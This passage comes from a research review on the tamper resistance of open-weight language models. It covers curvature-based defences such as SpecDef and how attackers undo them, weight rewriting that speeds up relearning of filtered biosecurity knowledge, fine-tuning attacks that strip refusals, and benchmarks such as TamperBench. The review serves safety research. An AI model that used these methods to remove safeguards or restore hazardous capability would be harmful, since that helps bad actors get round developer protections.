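Here L limits how sharply the surface can curve, D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. Fine-tuning usually starts close to a solution, so D is hard to increase, and Rosati and colleagues increase L instead. By this formula, multiplying L by a million multiplies the number of steps by about a thousand.

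They raise the curvature without changing what the model does. A model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn gives the same output with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 1,000 and 0.001, because both products are 1. But in the second pair, a small change to the 0.001 weight changes the product by 1,000 times as much. Training changes the product at a speed proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first pair and about 1,000,000 for the second. To avoid overshooting, the attacker has to take steps about 500,000 times smaller, so every other weight in the model hardly moves.

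Their method, SpecDef, does this to a few layers of a real model by magnifying some of the numbers in each and adding another layer that cancels the effect. Treating ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights takes under 15 seconds. When the distortion was strong enough, every attack they tried on an unlearned version of Llama-3.1-8B broke the model, usually within about 10 steps, and the model's biosecurity score stayed near or below chance. Before any attack, the distortion changed scores on general tests by no more than about one point. Rosati and colleagues count a broken model as a success for the defence, as Henderson and colleagues had.

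The proof depends on assumptions that an attacker does not have to follow. The formula above assumes that the loss surface is smooth and bowl-shaped near the starting point, though a weaker version covers other smooth surfaces. The threat model excludes attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or copy one by distillation. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the attacker trains the weights as released, without first undoing the distortion.

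Formulas of this kind also give a number of steps that is always enough on a surface with a given curvature. Some surfaces with that curvature need fewer steps, so high curvature makes slow training likely but does not guarantee it. In experiments by Rosati and colleagues, a mild distortion sometimes made the attack faster when it used the adaptive training methods that most people use. SpecDef works only when the distortion is strong enough to make training collapse.

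### The proof that favours the attacker

Rosati and colleagues then proved how few resources an attacker needs to undo defences of this kind. An attacker who makes the model about k times larger can spread a distortion of size M over more layers, reducing it to the k-th root of M. Doubling the model reduces a distortion of 1,000,000 to 1,000, and tripling the model reduces it to 100. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, undoing the strongest distortion raised the memory needed from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time for each step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

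The defender can therefore increase the distortion enormously, while the attacker's costs grow only in proportion to the size of the enlarged model. The paper also argues that, under its assumptions about the network and the data, a defender who raises the curvature can slow training without limit only by changing the weight matrices, so the theorem applies to a whole class of defences. For deliberate attackers, the theorem establishes an upper bound on cost.

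Even that bound overstates SpecDef's protection, because its inventors concede that an attacker could simply merge the added layers back into their neighbours. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), a paper on another kind of lock, describes a defence built on the two-weight trick as "trivially broken". An attacker can find the imbalance by inspecting the sizes of the weights and then correct it.

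Rosati and colleagues think that slowing down training could still deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state developing weapons.

### No information, but fast recovery

This left open whether some other property of the weights could guarantee slow recovery. The obvious candidate was a complete absence of hazardous information. In their October 2026 paper on removal and tamper resistance, Rosati and colleagues defined the quantity that such a guarantee would have to limit:

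recovery time = the smallest number of steps after which the model's average error on the attack data is at most ε

If the error never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite. For a family of attacks, it is the time taken by the fastest one, so it is a version of the minimum attack cost, measured in training steps. Any work the attacker does before training begins has to be counted separately.

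A certificate is a lower bound on recovery time, calculated from some property of the released model, that holds for every model and attack it covers. If a certificate gives a bound of 500 steps for every model with a certain property, one such model that recovers in 100 steps disproves it. Rosati and colleagues asked whether a certificate could be calculated from mutual information alone, which Deeb and Roger had used to define removal.

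They considered how much information the weights contain about the hazardous documents that the filter left out, for filtering, and how much the model's activations contain about the right answers, for unlearning. A tiny model shows that both can be zero while recovery takes one training step. Its input x is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is always x. The model computes a · x, and its only weight for this task, a, is 0. It always outputs 0, so its output contains no information about the answer, and it has never trained on a hazardous example. Its error is ½(a − 1)², and the slope at a = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then gets every answer right.

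The model has no knowledge of the task, but its input already contains what the task needs, and the model can use it after one adjustment. A large model is far more complicated, but a related worry applies to filtering. A model trained on a lot of ordinary biology has much of what it needs to learn the hazardous part quickly, even if it was never trained on a hazardous document.

Two models with identical information can also recover at very different speeds. Suppose a model computes a · b · x. The settings a = 0, b = 1 and a = 0, b = 0 both give an output of 0 for every input. Ordinary gradient descent reaches the right answer in one step from the first setting, but it never moves from the second, because both slopes are zero. An attacker could still change b by hand. But the example shows that a model with zero information can have any recovery time from one step to infinity.

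Recovery can also be slow while the information remains in the weights. Rosati and colleagues describe a one-weight model that sees a single hazardous example, labelled 1 or −1, among many harmless ones labelled 0. With a step size of 0.5, the hazardous example moves the weight to 0.5 or −0.5, and each later harmless example halves it. After three harmless examples, the weight is 0.0625 or −0.0625. The label can still be read exactly from the weight's sign, but the model is further from the right answer than one that saw the hazardous example last, so relearning the label takes longer.

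These results undermine the theory behind RepNoise, that removing information about harmful text from a model's activations makes the model slow to retrain. The October paper claims only that removing information does not imply slow recovery without further assumptions about how the attack proceeds, not that removal is useless.

### Rewriting the Deep Ignorance models

The two-weight example also explains the paper's most disputed experiment. Because many sets of weights produce the same model behaviour, an attacker can swap one set for another before training. The swap adds no knowledge, but it can change how fast the model learns. A certificate based on information alone must therefore hold for whichever of these equivalent sets learns fastest.

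Rosati and colleagues first tried this on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, after unlearning two categories of news. In a single pair of runs, rewriting the weights without changing the model's outputs cut the number of steps needed to relearn the categories from 280 to 25. A version that had never been adapted to the news categories learned them in about 75 steps, faster than the unlearned model without rewriting. But that version was much worse at the categories the model was supposed to keep, so the comparison is rough.

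They then took the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrote the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered model to learn more slowly. The rewriting multiplied some weights and divided others so that the changes cancelled out. It took one pass over part of the weights and needed no training or extra data. They compared both rewritten models with the originals.

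In each case, they fine-tuned the model for 293 steps on 1,172 WMDP biosecurity questions and tested it on 100 others. They ran every attack with three random seeds. The table shows average accuracy in per cent and the median number of steps before accuracy on the training questions reached 60%.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to 60% on training questions |
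|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

On the training questions, rewriting erased the filtered model's advantage, so that it ended level with the original unfiltered model and reached 60% after the same number of steps. Rewriting the unfiltered model reversed the ranking: it then took 225 steps to reach 60%, against 150 for the filtered model. The apparent benefit of filtering therefore depended partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights the attacker started from.

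Rosati and colleagues write in their introduction that the *Deep Ignorance* results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular weights chosen to represent the model. They later limit the conclusion to "these runs and budget", which fits the evidence better. Accuracy on the training questions partly measures how well a model memorises answers it has just seen, so the held-out questions are a better test of recovered knowledge. On the held-out questions, rewriting raised the filtered model's accuracy from 45.3% to 54.0%, closing about three-fifths of its gap to the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The reversal was also slight on those questions, at 42.7% against 45.3%, and results varied by 4 to 5 points between seeds.

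The speeds are also coarse, because Rosati and colleagues measured accuracy only every 25 steps. The two original models, at 125 and 150 steps, are one measurement apart. The questions also came from the full WMDP set, so some of the filtered model's improvement may be skill at multiple-choice tests, which O'Brien and colleagues had tried to exclude.

The test also used only 293 training steps, with one method at one intensity, while the original claim by O'Brien and colleagues covered 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers. The mathematics applies only to plain gradient descent, and Rosati and colleagues say that other training methods need their own analysis. It is unknown whether rewriting would help an attacker as much over 305 million tokens.

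The design also favoured one side, because Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered model to learn faster but did not try the same on the unfiltered model. If rewriting also sped up the unfiltered model, some of the filtered model's advantage might return. Slowing down the unfiltered model proves that a gap in recovery speed can appear without filtering. It does not make that model safer, because an attacker could reverse the rewriting just as easily.

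O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. The new experiment is compatible with their stated result, which is resistance to the particular attacks they ran, but it weakens the inference that filtering caused all of the difference in recovery speed. Testing that inference would require running the same search on both models for a set of weights that recovers faster, then running attacks as long as the original ones and scoring them on questions that neither model can answer by guessing.

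## 2026: standard tests, cheaper attacks and what developers do instead

The dispute over the *Deep Ignorance* models was partly about which attacks researchers had run. In 2026, other groups tried to make such results comparable by running the same attacks on many models, and few defences performed well. Meanwhile, some developers and advisory bodies were asking how dangerous a model would be after someone removed its safeguards.

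### The most harmful model that still works

Saad Hossain, Tom Tseng and their colleagues published *TamperBench* in February 2026 and revised it for KDD, a data-mining conference, that August. Their toolkit tests whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests, not whether it has lost hazardous knowledge, so its results are only indirect evidence about unlearning and data filtering.

The tests covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none with more than 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had protected, one of them with TAR. Two of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one disturbed the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

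For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. A scoring program called StrongREJECT rated replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. For example, a model might score 45% on MMLU-Pro before the attack. If one variation raises its harmfulness to 0.95 but cuts its MMLU-Pro score to 20%, and another raises its harmfulness to 0.85 and leaves the score at 42%, the search records 0.85.

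This rule avoids two weaknesses of earlier tests. Taking the most harmful result prevents many failed attacks from hiding the one that worked, as happened with TAR's average. The limit on lost ability excludes badly damaged models that only appear harmful. Without this limit, the search lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Each of the 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Among the protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CRL, a method derived from circuit breaking, reached 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest improvement in the test. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

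The team itself also applied seven defences to three models. Four changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others left the Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 7% to 9%, and attackers could still make those models harmful. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The abstract of *TamperBench* changed between versions, as the TAR paper's had. The February version named the defence Triplet as a leading method. The KDD version names no leading method and reports that current defences "largely fail to withstand attack sweeps".

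### Scoring the whole attack

A test at the end of an attack cannot distinguish a defence that fails at step 50 from one that holds for 400 steps and then collapses. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, a framework they presented at an ICLR workshop, therefore measured each model every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. They adapted four attacks from the TAR paper, and they did test hazardous knowledge. At each reading,

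score = (1 − WMDP biosecurity accuracy) × general ability

General ability is average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. The final score, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve of these readings. The published values are all below 1, so they are in effect averages over the attack.

Suppose a model starts with 30% accuracy on WMDP and 60% in general ability, for a score of (1 − 0.30) × 0.60 = 0.42. An attack that raises WMDP accuracy to 65% without reducing general ability lowers the score to 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21. If the drop occurs between steps 400 and 500 of a 500-step attack, the average score over the attack is about 0.40. If it occurs in the first 100 steps, the average is about 0.23, although the final score is 0.21 in both cases.

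Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models. The table shows seven of them.

| Rank | Model | Defence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | None | 0.194 |
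| 11 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during safety training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance, did best of the three defences. It beat the undefended Llama model by only 0.005, which is far too little to mean much with 100 questions per test. The comparison is also between two different models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

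Two models with no special defence ranked highest. A model that never learned much biology scores well on safety even if an attacker could easily teach it, so the score does not distinguish ignorance from resistance to attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest, but did not test, that Phi-3-Mini may have ranked so high because of its carefully made synthetic training data, which would make it an accidental case of data filtering.

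TAR came last, scoring 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety score was 0.917, which implies a WMDP accuracy of about 8%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to name any option. Its general ability averaged 14%, which fits the nonsense Qi and colleagues had found in its written answers.

TAR therefore did best in one of the 2026 tests and worst in the other. The limit on lost ability in *TamperBench* covers only damage done by the attack, so the test did not penalise TAR for damage it had already done. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiplied every reading by general ability, so their results reflected that damage from the start. A developer who quotes either result without its scoring rule could mislead readers about TAR.

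### Attackers who keep going, or never train at all

A standard test still stops after an amount of training that the tester chose. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined what happens when the attacker trains for longer. They surveyed 15 defences and found that each protects against only a limited kind of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. They then built six of the defences into four open-weight models and fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful examples, making three passes through the set at each of three intensities.

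In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. Even a small rise would have counted, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest intensity, the final harmfulness scores of all six defended models were within 0.013 of the undefended model's. However, one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B throughout, and in several other runs the model became harmful only with a loss of general ability. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences can delay or disrupt an attack but should not yet count as durable protection.

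Studies from May to July 2026, including *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, found that attackers can also bypass fine-tuning defenses without training the model.

A safeguard can withstand 500 steps of fine-tuning, but that number doesn't measure how hard the model is to attack if the easiest attack involves no training. A claim about how hard every kind of tampering is has to use a unit that applies to all attacks, such as money, time or skill. Attacks without training are most serious for safeguards that leave the knowledge in the model, because these attacks can bring out much less from a model that never learned the subject.

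### What an attack costs in money

The computing for the longest attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models cost roughly $100 to $200, depending on the rental price. That attack restored little of the knowledge, so breaking the defence could cost more, or less if the attacker first rewrites the weights as Rosati and colleagues did. Either way, a few hundred dollars is unlikely to deter someone from a biological attack, which would also require a laboratory, materials and time.

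A barrier made of computing costs also shrinks after release, because the weights stay public while computing gets cheaper. If the cost of a given amount of training falls by a constant factor each year, then

cost needed today = cost wanted later × (yearly factor)^years

Suppose a developer wants an attack to cost at least $10,000 three years from now. If costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, roughly what better chips alone might bring, the attack must cost about $27,000 today. If better training methods increase that factor to 4.2 a year, it must cost about $740,000 today. The second rate is an extrapolation from uneven progress and could be badly wrong, but even at the first rate, the attack must cost more than a hundred times $200 today.

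Larger models might make up some of the difference. Each training step costs more on a larger model, but nobody knows how the number of steps changes, and it could fall because larger models learn more from each example. Suppose an attack costs $200 on a model with 7 billion weights. On a model ten times as large, it would cost $2,000 if the cost grew in proportion to size, about $630 if it grew with the square root of size, and $20,000 if it grew with the square.

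There is little evidence on how model size affects resistance to tampering. Glarou and Jaggi's combination of filtering and gradient ascent added more work for attackers in larger models, which is encouraging, but the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than any they trained. For refusals, *TamperBench* ran a few preliminary attacks on larger models and found no sign that they resist better. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

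### What an attack costs in skill

An attacker's skill may matter more than their money. In a November 2026 framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker. Ordinary users do not change weights and rely on tools published by others. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can do full fine-tuning and build systems around the model. Well-resourced actors have data and computing comparable to a model developer's.

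Capable AI agents make these distinctions less reliable. Fine-tuning a model is mostly software engineering, and AI companies are building agents to do machine-learning research. An ordinary user with such an agent might be able to do what previously took a skilled developer. If so, the main barrier to tampering would be money, which looks like the weakest one.

This argument is plausible, but none of the tests above compared attackers with and without an agent. Attackers may also need more than engineering help. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that good training data would be the hardest thing to get, and an agent that can write a training program may not be able to tell accurate hazardous material from nonsense. Providers of closed agents can refuse to help, though an attacker could use an open-weight agent instead.

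### What modest barriers still stop

A reply to all this is that most people who might misuse a model are not determined attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, includes the case of safeguards that skilled users can remove. If other costs and benefits are equal, such safeguards are worthwhile when

δ · m > β · f · d

Here δ is the share of opportunistic misuse that the safeguard deters, and m is the harm from that misuse. The friction that the safeguard causes for defenders, such as security researchers, is f, while d measures how far the model reaches them and β weights their loss. Suppose m is 10 and δ is 0.6, so the safeguard prevents 6 units of harm. If β · d is 20 and f is 0.2, defenders lose 4, so the safeguard is worth having even though anyone skilled can remove it. If f is 0.4, they lose 8 and the safeguard does more harm than good.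 These figures are invented, and any of the quantities would be hard to measure.

The *TamperBench* results offer some support for the reply. *TamperBench* also tested a weak attack, limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. After tuning against that attack, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR cut it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, the same defences left harmfulness at 0.82 or above. Tuning a defence against the attack used to test it favours the defence, but the results are at least evidence that small attacks can fail where larger ones succeed.

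Safeguards can also be lost by accident, when nobody is trying to defeat them. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised average harmfulness to 0.35 in the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to 0.26 in the CRL version. CRL therefore helped somewhat against accidents, though it hardly helped against malicious attacks. Tse and colleagues make a similar argument for separate filter programs that developers ship with the weights. Anyone can switch them off, but they still prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give other companies a starting point for their own safeguards.

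The reply is weaker against deliberate misuse, because a barrier that stops most people may only delay misuse until one capable person shares a modified copy.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that cannot rely on a safeguard to last can remove it and measure what the model can do without it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss-120b stop refusing requests, and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

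Fine-tuning reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% and left general ability about the same. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse than o3 on the others. It did well on written questions but fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web access.

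OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The main advantage of this reasoning over a cost claim is that it doesn't depend on how long any safeguard lasts. But it has a similar weakness, because someone else might produce a more dangerous model than Wallace and colleagues did, although their large budget makes this less likely. They also compared the worst-case version of gpt-oss with rival open-weight models that they hadn't fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the rivals in the same way would probably have made the added risk from gpt-oss look smaller.

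The study may also explain why filtering appeared to do little for gpt-oss. The training data for gpt-oss contained about half as much biology-related text as that of o4-mini, a comparable closed model, yet the two models performed about equally in biology. Halving the biology text is a much weaker intervention than O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

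In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) offer developers a measurement that takes fewer resources. They multiply a model's WMDP accuracy by the share of dangerous requests it complies with, and call the product its effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference between this figure before and after someone removes the safeguards. In an invented example, a model that scores 70% on WMDP and complies with 10% of dangerous requests has an effective dangerous capability of 7%. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the figure rises to 66.5%, a gap of 59.5 points.

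Dombrowski and colleagues measured Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. One way they removed safeguards was to fine-tune the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The gap between models with and without safeguards widened as models grew, mainly because larger models know more, so removing their refusals exposes more knowledge. This doesn't show whether safeguards on larger models are harder to remove. The calculation also assumes that a model answers dangerous requests as competently as it answers exam questions.

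Few developers report anything comparable. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten popular open-weight language models released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, none mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only the gpt-oss report included tests of harmful fine-tuning. They caution that a developer may have used a safeguard without reporting it. They add that no toolkit yet covers the full range of tampering, and that without common tests, developers have an incentive to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards.

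### What official guidance asks for

International guidance now treats removal of safeguards as something developers should plan for. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues report that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls tamper-resistant training promising but so far difficult to achieve robustly. They also note that developers cannot observe or withdraw downloaded copies, citing sources that include a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on monitoring deployed systems.

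These documents focus more on what to measure than on what to do with the result. Tse and colleagues tie the result to a release decision. They propose that a developer publish the weights freely only if the risk is acceptable for both the original model and maliciously fine-tuned versions. If the risk is tolerable only with protections, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, and if the model crosses a red line, it should suspend the release. They also want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and wider uncertainty in estimates of the remaining risk, but they do not say how much lower or wider.

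Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened access more widely through its own interface. It published the weights only when its safety evaluations were complete. Casper and colleagues found in their survey that the report on the company's earlier GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard they looked for, one of which was staged release.

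When developers compare a new model with those already available, as OpenAI did, small increases in risk can add up to a large one, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues take this point from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold.
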